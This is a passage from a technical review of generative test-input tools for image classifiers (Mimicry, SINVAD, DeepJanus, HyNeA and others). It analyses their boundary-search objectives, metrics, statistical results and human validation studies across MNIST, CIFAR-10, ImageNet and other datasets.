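Whether this happens depends on which class the program compares with the source class. If the target is always the class that ranked second for the source image, the last row of the table scores a perfect 0. If the program picks the most probable class other than the source in each new image, it compares 0.10 with 0.80 and gets a balance of 0.78. Under this second rule, a balance of 0 always means that the source class ties for first place.

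The paper describes the comparison class as the classifier's second most likely class, which allows a third reading. Once an image has crossed the boundary, with probabilities of 0.45 for the source and 0.52 for the target, the second most likely class is the source. Comparing the source with itself gives a perfect but meaningless 0, so a developer writing a similar tool should explicitly exclude the source class.

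Even the best of these rules accepts the image in the third row of the table, where three classes have nearly equal probabilities. That image lies close to a decision boundary, but it is a poor example of confusion between two particular classes. Using the boundary distance as the objective would fix this, and the program already has the probabilities needed to compute it.

The boundary distance has a weakness when there are many classes. If an ImageNet classifier gives 0.05 to each of the two leading classes and spreads the rest thinly over the other 998, the image is exactly on the boundary, but its distance is about 0.64. The distance therefore depends both on how close the two leading classes are to a tie and on how much probability the other classes receive.

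### The comparison with SINVAD and DeepJanus

The study covers MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the first ten classes of ImageNet, which are tench, goldfish, three sharks, two rays, cock, hen and ostrich. Every classifier tested is a WideResNet-50-2, a 50-layer network with wider layers than the standard design. Accuracy was above 90% on the first three datasets, 81% on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on ImageNet. Using one architecture makes the datasets easier to compare, but doesn't show how the tools would perform with other networks.

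Weißl and colleagues trained their own StyleGAN2 generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and used existing generators for the other two datasets. The ImageNet images measured 128 × 128 pixels. They ran SINVAD with the VAEs published with it. DeepJanus needs to represent images as curves, so they ran it only on the first three datasets.

For each dataset, each tool looked for ten candidates in each of ten classes, 100 in all, and could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per candidate. This allowed up to 19.5 million queries across all tools and datasets.

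Comparing boundary distances favours Mimicry, because Mimicry's objective is close to what is being measured. DeepJanus's objective doesn't reward moving an image closer to a tie once the search has found a frontier pair, so a larger distance doesn't mean that DeepJanus failed at its own task. SINVAD, as published, reaches near ties only indirectly.

The study also uses two less familiar measures. One of them, label coverage, is how evenly the target labels are spread over the possible classes. A value of 1 is supposed to mean a perfectly even spread, and 0 that every candidate has the same target. The 2024 version used the same name for the share of possible wrong labels that a tool reached, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

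Laplacian variance measures how sharply the change between the source image and the result varies from pixel to pixel. Blurring usually gives a low value and redrawing a shape a higher one. The measure cannot distinguish a meaningful change from noise, and with the usual Laplacian filter, independent noise in every pixel produces a variance 20 times that of the noise. The researchers also warn that DeepJanus scores high because the pixels in its images are mostly black or white.

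Weißl and colleagues tested whether Mimicry did better than a baseline on each measure. The table gives the p-values, with 0.05 as the threshold for significance.

| Dataset and baseline | Boundary distance | Laplacian variance | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SINVAD | 0.283 | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | < 0.001 | about 1 | 0.998 |
| Fashion-MNIST, SINVAD | < 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.998 |
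| Fashion-MNIST, DeepJanus | 0.005 | about 1 | 0.32 |
| SVHN, SINVAD | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.213 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | < 0.001 | about 1 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, SINVAD | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Mimicry came significantly closer to the boundary in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was SINVAD on MNIST, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

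The evidence on label coverage is much weaker. According to the paper's summary, Mimicry is significantly better on this measure, but only three of the eight comparisons support that. The tests were one-sided, so a p-value close to 1 suggests a difference in the opposite direction. Both baselines probably had better coverage than Mimicry on MNIST, and SINVAD probably did on Fashion-MNIST.

The way the study measures coverage adds to the doubt. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares cumulative distributions and so depends on how the classes are numbered. With nine possible targets, the distance from an even spread is 0.89 if every image has the first target and 0.44 if every image has the fifth, although both sets are equally one-sided.

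The p-value for ImageNet, about 10⁻⁴⁰, is also too small for a test that compares one coverage value per source class. That would be the obvious test, because coverage is a property of a set of images. With only ten values per tool, however, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000005. The calculation must have used many more values, and they were probably not independent.

### Candidates that lose their source class

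A search for the border of class 5 is of little use if it ends at the border between classes 3 and 8. The escape ratio is the share of candidates for which the classifier's two most probable classes no longer include the source class.

| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| SVHN | 1% | 23% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | not tested |
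| ImageNet | 7% | 59% | not tested |

The clearest result in Mimicry's favour is on SVHN, where it lost the source class in about one candidate in 100, compared with roughly one in four for the other tools.

A good boundary search needs a low escape ratio, but a low ratio isn't sufficient, since a tool that returned every source image unchanged would score a perfect 0. The ratio can also fail to detect the flaw in the confidence balance. If an image has probabilities of 0.11 for the source, 0.09 for the target and 0.80 for a third class, it doesn't count as an escape because the source is still in second place. Such an image would have a large boundary distance, and Mimicry's low distances suggest that the problem was uncommon in the experiments.

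Weißl and colleagues claim in the published abstract that Mimicry's images were up to 25 times closer to the boundary. A ratio like this can describe very different results. It could separate distances of 0.002 and 0.05, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.501 and 0.499 for one tool and 0.535 and 0.465 for the other. Both would be good enough for most purposes. It could also separate distances of 0.028 and 0.7, and the second image would then be far from a tie. The number of candidates below a fixed distance, such as 0.1, would be more useful to a tester.

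### Run time and the early stop

Mimicry's better results take much more computing time. For 15,000 queries on MNIST, Mimicry took 79 seconds on average and SINVAD took 3.3. On ImageNet, Mimicry took 413 seconds and SINVAD took 7.8. At the full budget, 100 candidates would take Mimicry about 2.2 hours on MNIST and 11.5 hours on ImageNet.

DeepJanus took 3.9 seconds on MNIST but 105 seconds on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 258 seconds. Its mutations rely on certain patterns in the curves, so the search is slow when those patterns are missing.

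Comparing tools at a fixed number of queries is fair when running the classifier takes most of the time. Here the generator takes most of the time, because all the tools query the same classifier on each dataset. On MNIST, a tester with 79 seconds could run SINVAD about 24 times from different starting images or random changes and keep the best result. Since SINVAD and Mimicry already showed no statistically significant difference in boundary distance there, SINVAD may be the better choice for simple digits.

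SINVAD reduces the size of its random changes when it makes no progress and eventually stops. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped at the earliest point its rules allowed, without using up its budget. The comparison on these datasets is therefore between a full search by Mimicry and a SINVAD search that had hardly started.

This matters for the claim that Mimicry's advantage grows with data complexity, because much of the evidence comes from these two datasets. Restarting SINVAD or adjusting its mutation size might have narrowed the gap. Kang and colleagues had earlier shown on ImageNet-32 that SINVAD can produce near ties from small photographs under other conditions.

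Because SINVAD's search stopped so early, much of the blur in its images may come from detail that the VAE lost when it first encoded the photograph. On their project page, Weißl and colleagues instead attribute the blur to the way SINVAD manipulates images. Model size is an unlikely explanation, at least on CIFAR-10, where SINVAD's VAE had 83 million parameters and Mimicry's generator had 20 million.

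The SVHN results are better evidence for Mimicry. The paper reports no such minimal stop on that dataset, and Mimicry was still significantly closer to the boundary and escaped far less often.

However, none of the comparisons shows that giving each layer its own weight helps. Mimicry also differs from SINVAD in its generator, objective and optimiser. The study omits the natural baseline, which is bisection along the diagonal between the same two StyleGAN codes. If a dozen bisection queries brought the classifier as close to a tie as 15,000 do, the longer search would be justified only by the variety of its results.

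### What the optimiser did with the weights

Weißl and colleagues recorded the final weights for every candidate. Most were close to 0 or 1, so the new version often behaved much like the old one, leaving some layers almost unchanged and others almost completely swapped. The weights were more spread out on the more complex datasets, except CIFAR-10.

The novelty score may be pushing the weights towards 0 and 1, because it rewards distance between weight lists, and the corners of a cube are farther apart than points near its centre. A second experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the novelty score and kept only the confidence balance, the weights became more evenly distributed, and some layers clearly tended towards particular weights.

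Two classes can be nearly tied when only some of the weights are intermediate. If seven layers are fully swapped or fully kept, adjusting the weight of the eighth may be enough to make the classifier's confidence in the two classes nearly equal. The weights can therefore closely resemble those of layer swapping and still give the search the fine control that swaps lack.

If the novelty score moves a layer's weight to 0, that layer may have little to do with the classifier's decision, so developers cannot tell which layers matter from the distribution of weights over a whole dataset. To find out, a tester could start from a finished boundary input, reset one weight at a time to the source's value and measure how much the classifier's probabilities change.

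On CIFAR-10 with the novelty score, the weights of some coarse layers tended to be low. If these weights are the κ in the formula, those layers took more of their style from the target than from the source. Coarse styles are the most likely to change what an image shows, so their use here is one reason to look closely at the human ratings.

### What people saw

For the human study, Weißl and colleagues recruited 30 people per dataset through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 per dataset passed an attention check. Participants saw ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised, or indicated that they recognised none.

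The table gives average percentages. "Source seen" measures label preservation, and "any class" measures validity. "Either" is the sum of the source and target columns, as in the paper.

| Dataset | Tool | Source seen | Target seen | Either | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46.0 | 42.2 | 88.2 | 96.5 |
| | SINVAD | 36.0 | 26.8 | 62.8 | 79.0 |
| | DeepJanus | 69.0 | 9.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
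| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 41.7 | 28.0 | 69.7 | 94.4 |
| | SINVAD | 27.2 | 21.0 | 48.1 | 75.7 |
| | DeepJanus | 26.6 | 20.7 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24.0 | 32.5 | 56.5 | 86.5 |
| | SINVAD | 13.4 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 67.3 |
| | DeepJanus | 32.8 | 7.8 | 40.5 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47.0 | 8.9 | 55.9 | 80.3 |
| | SINVAD | 25.5 | 12.0 | 37.5 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 18.8 | 6.4 | 25.2 | 71.1 |
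| | SINVAD | 24.3 | 6.4 | 30.7 | 70.7 |

A label preservation of 46% can be a good result for boundary inputs, though it would be poor for a misclassification search, where each image is supposed to keep its original label. Suppose a series of images turns gradually from a 5 into a 6, and people and the classifier switch labels at the same point. At that point, the classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.5. Nearly everyone sees either a 5 or a 6, in about equal numbers, so label preservation is near 50%.

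If the classifier's tie comes earlier in the series, most people still see a 5, so label preservation is high. The image exposes a weakness because the classifier scores 5 and 6 equally on a digit that people find clear. If the tie comes later, most people already see a 6, and the weakness is that the classifier kept predicting 5 for too long.

A low figure for both classes is a worse sign than either of these. It means that people saw a third class or nothing they recognised. There is then no human boundary to compare with the classifier's, so nobody can tell whether the classifier should be undecided about the image.

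By this standard, Mimicry did best on MNIST. People saw the source in 46% of the ratings and the target in 42%, close to an even split. DeepJanus's 69% and 9% may interest a tester more, since people still recognised the source digit in most of its images. The paper omits MNIST when it lists the exceptions to Mimicry's lead in label preservation. Mimicry led on only two of the five datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

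The averages cannot show whether individual images were ambiguous. They would also be 50% and 50% if everyone saw the source in five of the ten images and the target in the other five. All ten images would then be clear to people, and the classifier's uncertainty about them would be unjustified. Distinguishing these cases requires the ratings for each image. With only ten images per tool and dataset, one or two unusual ones can also shift an average considerably, however many people rate them.

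On CIFAR-10, people saw the source class in Mimicry's images about five times as often as the target class. The classifier was less accurate on this dataset than on the three simpler ones, and it may have been uncertain about images that people could recognise. Alternatively, the mixing may have damaged the images without adding anything recognisable from the target class. A quarter of the ratings named some other class, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

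The published claim of up to 36% higher validity also comes from CIFAR-10, where validity was 80.3% for Mimicry and 58.9% for SINVAD. That is a difference of 21 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms. On ImageNet, the most complex dataset, the difference was 0.4 points.

### ImageNet

People recognised the source or target class in only 25% of the ratings of Mimicry's ImageNet images, compared with 31% for SINVAD's. Both figures may be slightly too high, because a person who selected both classes is counted twice. In at least 46% of the ratings of Mimicry's images, people recognised some class, but neither of these two.

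Some of these answers may reflect the choice of classes. Seven of the ten are fish, including three sharks and two rays. Someone who clearly sees a shark but confuses a tiger shark with a great white counts as having seen a different class. The classifier also has 1,000 classes, and people could not have selected a target outside the ten they were offered. Ratings of unaltered StyleGAN images would have shown how much of the problem existed before mixing.

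Weißl and colleagues offer another explanation. SINVAD mostly blurs a real photograph, and a blurred shark is still recognisable at this resolution, while Mimicry may combine two animals into something unfamiliar. This is plausible, and it means SINVAD's higher figure isn't evidence of a better boundary search. According to the escape ratios, the classifier no longer ranked the source class among its top two for 59% of SINVAD's images.

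Riccio and Tonella found that a well-trained driving system failed almost only on unrealistic roads, which suggests that it behaved soundly on realistic ones. It is unsafe to draw the same inference about a classifier from Mimicry's unrecognisable images, because neither of Mimicry's objectives rewards images that people can recognise. The search may settle on a tie in an unrecognisable image even when a clear image elsewhere in the cube also gives a tie.

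Four of the researchers behind Mimicry have since tried a different generator. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) present HyNeA, which steers a diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They write that GANs and VAEs lack the capacity for more detailed images, and that tools which recombine latent codes, as Mimicry does, often introduce visible artefacts that make failures harder to interpret. This criticism is consistent with the ImageNet ratings, but the researchers have an interest in promoting their new tool.

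HyNeA also has a different goal, which is to find images that people still label correctly but the classifier does not, rather than images on which two classes nearly tie. Weissl and colleagues report that people rated its images as up to 90% more realistic than those of the earlier tools. That is encouraging for generating detailed test images, but it does not show that a diffusion model would find better boundary inputs if the search had to make the classifier about equally confident in two classes.

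## How the generator shapes the frontier that is found

A search over latent codes can return only images that its generator can produce. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a classifier's decision boundary is normally a surface of 783 dimensions in the space of all possible images. SINVAD's VAE generates digits from codes of 400 numbers, so those digits form a surface of at most 400 dimensions. The search can find boundary inputs only where the two surfaces meet. Most of the remaining boundary lies among images of random noise, which don't matter for testing, but some of it may lie among realistic digits that the VAE never learned to generate.

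### Missing images, bad images and shared training data

If the generator was trained on almost no 7s with a crossbar, a search is unlikely to expose the classifier's errors on them. The search results may then look the same as those for a classifier that reads crossbars correctly. The same problem arises with faces that are rare in a VAE's training data.

A generator that renders a class badly causes the opposite problem, false failures like those from SINVAD's VAE. Searching makes this worse because it rewards any image that changes the label, so it tends to favour the codes that the generator renders worst.

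Weissl and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens in GIFTbench, a benchmark tool by Maryam and colleagues that repeatedly adds random noise to a diffusion model's latent code. The model is designed for codes whose numbers have a variance of 1, and each addition increases the variance. Weissl and colleagues counted a code as unreliable if its squared length exceeded the 99th percentile for ordinary random codes. For a code of 4,096 numbers, that limit is only about 5% above the typical squared length, so a 5% increase in variance puts roughly half of the codes beyond it. In their experiments, GIFTbench ran for an average of 28 rounds on ImageNet and 9 on driving scenes, and they estimated that the chance of an unreliable code was more than one half in both cases. They were comparing GIFTbench with their own tool, but this does not affect the calculation.

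A codebook only partly prevents implausible images. Duan and colleagues write that quantisation keeps LATTE's images plausible, but the quantiser picks each codebook entry separately, so an image can still combine familiar parts in an unusual way.

The generator and the classifier also often learn from the same images. For example, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both on MNIST in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. If a kind of digit is missing from the shared images, the classifier is unprepared for it, and the generator cannot draw it to expose the problem. Wrong labels can also hide errors when the generator draws a requested class. If some 4s are labeled 9, the generator may draw a 4 when the tester requests a 9, and a classifier that learned the same mistake will label it 9 too.

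Training the generator and the classifier on the same data has one advantage for a tester. If the classifier fails on an image much like those it learned from, the developer can't attribute the failure to unfamiliar images. To find gaps in the training data, though, a tester needs a generator trained on another collection, such as digits written in a different country.

The classifier also matters. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) attached simple classifiers to several pretrained networks and searched for small changes that altered the prediction. Models with similar accuracy gave substantially different results, and replacing only the final classifier changed the results while hardly affecting accuracy. They attribute the differences to the combination of how close the boundary is and how much real data lies nearby.

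### Truncation

Merabishvili and colleagues tested the generator's influence more directly by changing one of its settings. Truncation moves an intermediate latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The number ψ is the fraction of w's distance from the average code that remains. Suppose two entries of the average code are 1.0 and −0.5, and the corresponding entries of w are 3.0 and 0.5. The differences are 2.0 and 1.0. With ψ = 0.6 they shrink to 1.2 and 0.6, which gives new entries of 2.2 and 0.1. With ψ = 1, w does not change.

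Lower values of the truncation parameter ψ usually produce more typical images with less variety. They also shorten the path between two codes, since truncating both by the same ψ multiplies the difference between them by ψ. At ψ = 0.6, the path is 40% shorter. The search no longer reaches the most unusual images, which may include some that the classifier handles badly.

The study's main method combines truncation with style mixing:

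1. Generate an image at ψ = 1 and check that the classifier assigns it to the requested class with enough confidence and a large enough lead over the next class.
2. Choose the most probable other classes as rivals.
3. Truncate the source code and a code for one rival by the same ψ.
4. Blend the two codes in selected layers with a single weight, and use binary search to find the smallest weight that changes the label.
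5. Keep the pair if the two images meet limits on structural similarity and pixel distance.

This is close to the plain bisection that Weißl and colleagues left out when they evaluated Mimicry, but Merabishvili and colleagues did not compare it with Mimicry's separate weights for each layer. The search also accepts any label other than the source class, so the class on the other side of the boundary can differ from the rival.

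The second method, first flip, uses only truncation. It lowers ψ from 1 in steps and stops at the first image with a new label. Since the steps are as large as 0.1, that image may lie well past the boundary.

Making an image more typical by truncation can change its label. The reason depends on the average code, which the paper describes only as a running average. If it averages all ten classes, truncation pulls a 7 towards a mixture of digits, and the new label may be partly justified. If each class has its own average, truncation produces a more typical 7, and the classifier's failure to recognise it would be a clearer fault. In one MNIST example, people rejected the original image although the classifier gave it the requested label. At ψ = 0.55, people accepted the image but the classifier mislabelled it.

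Adaptive truncation rescues starting codes that fail the check in step 1 by lowering ψ until the image passes, then begins the mixing search there. On MNIST, 12 of the 15 confirmed failures found with adaptive truncation came from rescued codes. This makes sense because an image that has only just reached the required confidence is probably already close to the boundary.

### Results for three datasets

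Merabishvili and colleagues used existing StyleGAN2 generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the human validation rates are based on 25 images with a changed label per setting.

Two assessors saw each image with the name of its source class, but did not know how the program had made it. They judged whether it was a valid example of that class and discussed disagreements until they agreed. Their judgments measure label preservation, although the paper calls it validity. Asking "What is this?" without naming the class would probably have been a stricter test.

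In the table below, diversity is the average LPIPS distance between pairs of confirmed images. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and higher values mean more variety.

| Dataset | Method | Starting codes | Confirmed, of 25 | Diversity | Printed fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixing, ψ = 1 | 504 | 11 (44%) | 0.194 | 2.18% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 518 | 12 (48%) | 0.224 | 2.31% |
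| | Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 461 | 16 (64%) | 0.215 | 3.47% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 549 | 14 (56%) | 0.190 | 2.55% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 (80%) | 0.152 | 4.39% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 (68%) | 0.143 | 3.79% |
| | Mixing, adaptive | 161 | 15 (60%) | 0.252 | 9.31% |
| | First flip | 499 | 19 (76%) | 0.156 | 3.80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixing, ψ = 1 | 431 | 23 (92%) | 0.240 | 5.33% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 502 | 24 (96%) | 0.236 | 4.78% |
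| | Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 718 | 25 (100%) | 0.173 | 3.48% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 706 | 25 (100%) | 0.203 | 3.54% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 (96%) | 0.166 | 6.12% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 526 | 25 (100%) | 0.170 | 4.75% |
| | Mixing, adaptive | 169 | 22 (88%) | 0.214 | 13.0% |
| | First flip | 93 | 25 (100%) | 0.227 | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, ψ = 1 | 275 | 13 (52%) | 0.424 | 4.72% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 249 | 13 (52%) | 0.404 | 5.22% |
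| | Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 252 | 16 (64%) | 0.400 | 6.34% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 249 | 15 (60%) | 0.406 | 6.02% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 (68%) | 0.383 | 10.7% |
| | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 118 | 16 (64%) | 0.338 | 13.5% |
| | Mixing, adaptive | 255 | 13 (52%) | 0.421 | 5.09% |
| | First flip | 266 | 16 (64%) | 0.386 | 6.01% |

The last column divides the number of confirmed images by the number of starting codes, as in 11 / 504 = 2.18%, so it measures yield. The paper's text defines fault detection differently, as the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong. By that definition every row would be 100%, because the assessors saw only images whose label had already changed.

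A high yield can mean that more codes led to a label change or that people confirmed more of the resulting images. On MNIST, adaptive mixing improved only the first. It needed 161 codes to produce 25 label changes, while mixing at ψ = 0.6 needed 455, but the assessors confirmed 15 images from adaptive mixing and 20 from ψ = 0.6.

On MNIST, assessors looked at 1.67 images for each confirmed failure with adaptive mixing, but only 1.25 at ψ = 0.6. This weakens the paper's claim that adaptive truncation minimises human effort. The paper measures effort in starting codes per confirmed image, which includes codes that a program rejects, even though these take no assessor's time.

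The paper also reaches two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, mixing finds more faults than truncation alone and improves validity and diversity. According to the later comparison, first flip is the most efficient method for finding faults. Neither conclusion holds for all three datasets. Adaptive mixing has the highest yield on MNIST (9.31% compared with 3.80% for first flip), but first flip does best on Fashion-MNIST (26.8% compared with 13.0% for adaptive mixing). On CIFAR-10, mixing with a fixed ψ of 0.5 is best at 13.5%, and adaptive mixing is hardly better than no truncation. People also confirmed more images from first flip than from adaptive mixing on every dataset.

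The text and the table also differ on some smaller figures. Without truncation, each confirmed MNIST image took an average of 42.00 starting codes according to the text, but 45.8 when calculated from the table. For Fashion-MNIST, the text reports that adaptive truncation reduced the number of codes from 526 at ψ = 0.6 to 161, but in the table 526 belongs to ψ = 0.5 and the adaptive method used 169. The counts also don't match the described procedure of 20 starting codes per class on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, or 200 in total.

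With 25 images per setting, most differences in the confirmation rate are too small to rank the methods. On CIFAR-10, the number of confirmed images ranges only from 13 to 17. The rise from 11 to 20 on MNIST is more convincing (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02), although the p-value is not corrected for picking the best of several settings. Diversity changed more consistently, falling by 26% on MNIST, 29% on Fashion-MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10 when ψ was lowered from 1 to 0.5.

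For the same MNIST classifier, changing only the generator's ψ setting raised the share of confirmed images from 44% to 80%. This matters when judging a classifier by how readable its frontier is, as the DeepJanus study did. A tester who compares two classifiers should therefore use the same ψ for both.

### How HyNeA steers a diffusion model

HyNeA does without the per-layer style codes that Mimicry mixes. It adds a correction to the output of blocks in a diffusion model's denoising network, and learns a separate set of corrections for each test image. The corrections come from a hypernetwork, which in HyNeA is a trainable copy of parts of the denoising network. The original network stays frozen. In simplified form, the output of a block becomes

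new output = F(z) + γ × G(z + c)

where F is the frozen block, G is its copy, z is the input and c is a signal computed from the classifier's prediction. The strength γ comes from a "zero layer", whose weights start at zero. If F gives 1.2 and G gives 0.8, the output is 1.2 when γ is 0 and 1.28 when γ is 0.1. The model therefore begins by drawing its usual image and departs from it gradually.

To make one test image, HyNeA takes these steps:

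1. Generate a starting image from random noise. For ImageNet, request a class and check that the classifier recognises it.
2. Copy the chosen blocks and set the zero layers to zero.
3. Convert the classifier's prediction into a signal with the dimensions the hypernetwork needs.
4. Run the complete denoising process and classify the final image.
5. Add the pixel distance from the starting image to a penalty for not predicting the target class.
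6. Trace this total back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce it.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the classifier gives a wrong label.

The penalty is the cross-entropy, −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the target class. It is 0.69 when p_t is 0.5 and 0.11 when p_t is 0.9, so it keeps falling as the search moves past a tie. Only the similarity term and the stopping rule keep the result near the boundary. HyNeA therefore finds targeted failures, and its evaluation does not measure how close the two leading probabilities are. The starting and final images can still form a frontier pair.

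HyNeA also needs access to the classifier's internals, because step 6 uses its gradients, which measure how each small change to the image would affect the output. Mimicry and SINVAD need only the output probabilities. A tester can also see from Mimicry's weights which layers took their style from the target, but HyNeA's many network weights can't be interpreted so simply.

### What HyNeA found and what it cost

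Weissl and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers (WideResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-M and the vision transformer ViT-L-16) on ten classes, with ten images per class from each tool. The table gives the range across the three classifiers, except for the human ratings, which cover all three together.

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| New label outside the starting image's top two | 0% | 12–52% | 75–84% |
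| Similarity to starting image (MS-SSIM) | 0.74–0.78 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.35–0.57 |
| Classifier runs per image | 17–25 | 2,485–2,529 | 282–700 |
| Seconds per image | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |
| People still saw the source class | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

HyNeA clearly did best at producing a chosen error while keeping the image similar. But Weissl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's, so the comparison does not test Mimicry's search for near ties. The tools also use different generators, and only HyNeA uses gradients, so the table can't show which of these explains HyNeA's better results.

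The reduction in classifier runs is also much larger than the reduction in time. On WideResNet-50, HyNeA needed about 1% as many runs as Mimicry, but each run took about 86 times as long because it involved the whole denoising process, so the average time per image was only 13% lower.

The human ratings cover only 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry and four from GIFTbench, judged by 11 people in one batch and nine in the other. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is still large enough to be statistically significant. About a fifth of the answers about HyNeA's images did not confirm the source class, so not all of its successful label changes were faults. People did not rate the unmodified starting images. Those ratings would have shown how much realism came from the diffusion model and how much the steering removed.

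In the experiment on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, each tool tried to reverse one of a classifier's judgements about attributes such as glasses or a smile. HyNeA succeeded every time, GIFTbench 47% of the time and Mimicry 1% of the time. The researchers explain that Mimicry had no way to request a face with the opposite attribute, so it had no suitable target code to move towards. A tester who ran only Mimicry might have wrongly concluded that the classifier was almost impossible to fool. HyNeA was slower, taking 221 seconds per image compared with 52 for Mimicry.

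In a third experiment, on driving scenes, HyNeA changed all the detections it targeted in an object detector, and GIFTbench changed about 72%.

### Diffusion searches that aim for a tie

Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model to search for boundary inputs in the strict sense. Their aim was to study why people see the same image differently, and they expected images that divide a classifier to divide people too. For the digits 3 and 7, their "uncertainty guidance" uses a cross-entropy with equal targets for both classes. In its usual form, this is

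loss = −½ log p(3) − ½ log p(7)

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when classes 3 and 7 each have a probability of 0.5. If three classes share the probability almost equally, it rises to about 1.09. If 3 and 7 have 0.1 each and a third class has 0.8, it is 2.30. The loss therefore avoids the flaw in Mimicry's confidence balance, which treats the last case as a perfect tie.

The program starts from noise and, after each denoising step, moves the image slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then keeps only images whose two highest class probabilities both exceed 0.4. Because it doesn't start from an image with a known class, the results are boundary inputs but not frontier pairs.

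Wei and colleagues also added a reward for images that look like digits. They asked people whether each of about 20,000 generated images was a digit, then trained a small network to predict the answers. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's judgements. When the images were generated without the diffusion model, using earlier methods, participants often could not recognise them and answered almost at random.

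In the main experiment, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, including some made with "controversial guidance", which pushes one classifier towards the first digit and another towards the second. For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers named one or both of the intended digits. But people agreed almost completely on about half of the images. If a classifier is tied on such an image, its uncertainty is hard to justify.

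The study counts an image as successfully dividing people if each intended digit received at least 10% of the answers and the two together received at least 80%. With about six answers per image, a single answer for a digit meets the 10% requirement. Even by this lenient rule, the success rate was above 35% for the pairs 1/7 and 4/9 but below 3% for 1/8. The classifier also has a boundary between 1 and 8, but the generator rarely produced an image there that looked like both digits.

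One classifier, a small VGG network, initially had uncertainty about these images that was almost unrelated to human uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.08. After further training on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applied a similar method to facial expressions, with 1,678 images and 66 participants.

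Steering a diffusion model in this way is technically difficult because the image is still noisy during most of the process, and an ordinary classifier is trained on clean images. The same problem arises in research on counterfactual explanations, which aims to find the smallest meaningful change that alters a prediction. *DocVCE* (2025), a method for document images, decodes the model's current estimate of the clean image before classifying it. HyNeA classifies only the finished image, but this requires tracing gradients through every step. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the generator. That suits someone who can choose the classifier, but a tester usually has to examine an existing one.

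Other methods cross the boundary before they generate the image. *BOOD* (2025) changes an image's features until the classifier's prediction switches, then uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate an image from them. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and moves a latent code to its mirror position across the approximate boundary. A score of 0.8 becomes −0.8, and moving the code half as far would put it exactly on that boundary. In both cases, a tester would have to run the real classifier on the finished image, because the generation step or the approximation may have shifted it away from that classifier's boundary.

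*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticises searches that stop just past the classifier's learned boundary. An image that the classifier has only just begun to call a 6 may lack the features of a real 6, because the true boundary between the digits lies further on. Such an image is a poor explanation of what a 6 looks like, but it is useful to a tester because the classifier has mislabelled it. LeapFactual can take its labels from human annotators instead of a classifier, so a tester could in principle use one generator to look for both boundaries and compare them.

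## What frontier inputs reveal that misclassification search does not

A misclassification search can use the same generators and starting images as a frontier search, but its goal is simpler because any image the classifier mislabels counts as a success. The 2025 benchmark by Maryam and colleagues shows that the two kinds of search can be very similar in practice.

### A search that stops at the first wrong label

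Maryam and colleagues score each image by its margin, which DeepJanus also uses to measure closeness to the boundary. Their search makes 25 noisy variants of a starting code, keeps the ten with the lowest margins, and combines and mutates these to refill the population. If the best margin stays the same, the search doubles the noise. When a margin falls below zero, the search stops and returns the image with the lowest margin.

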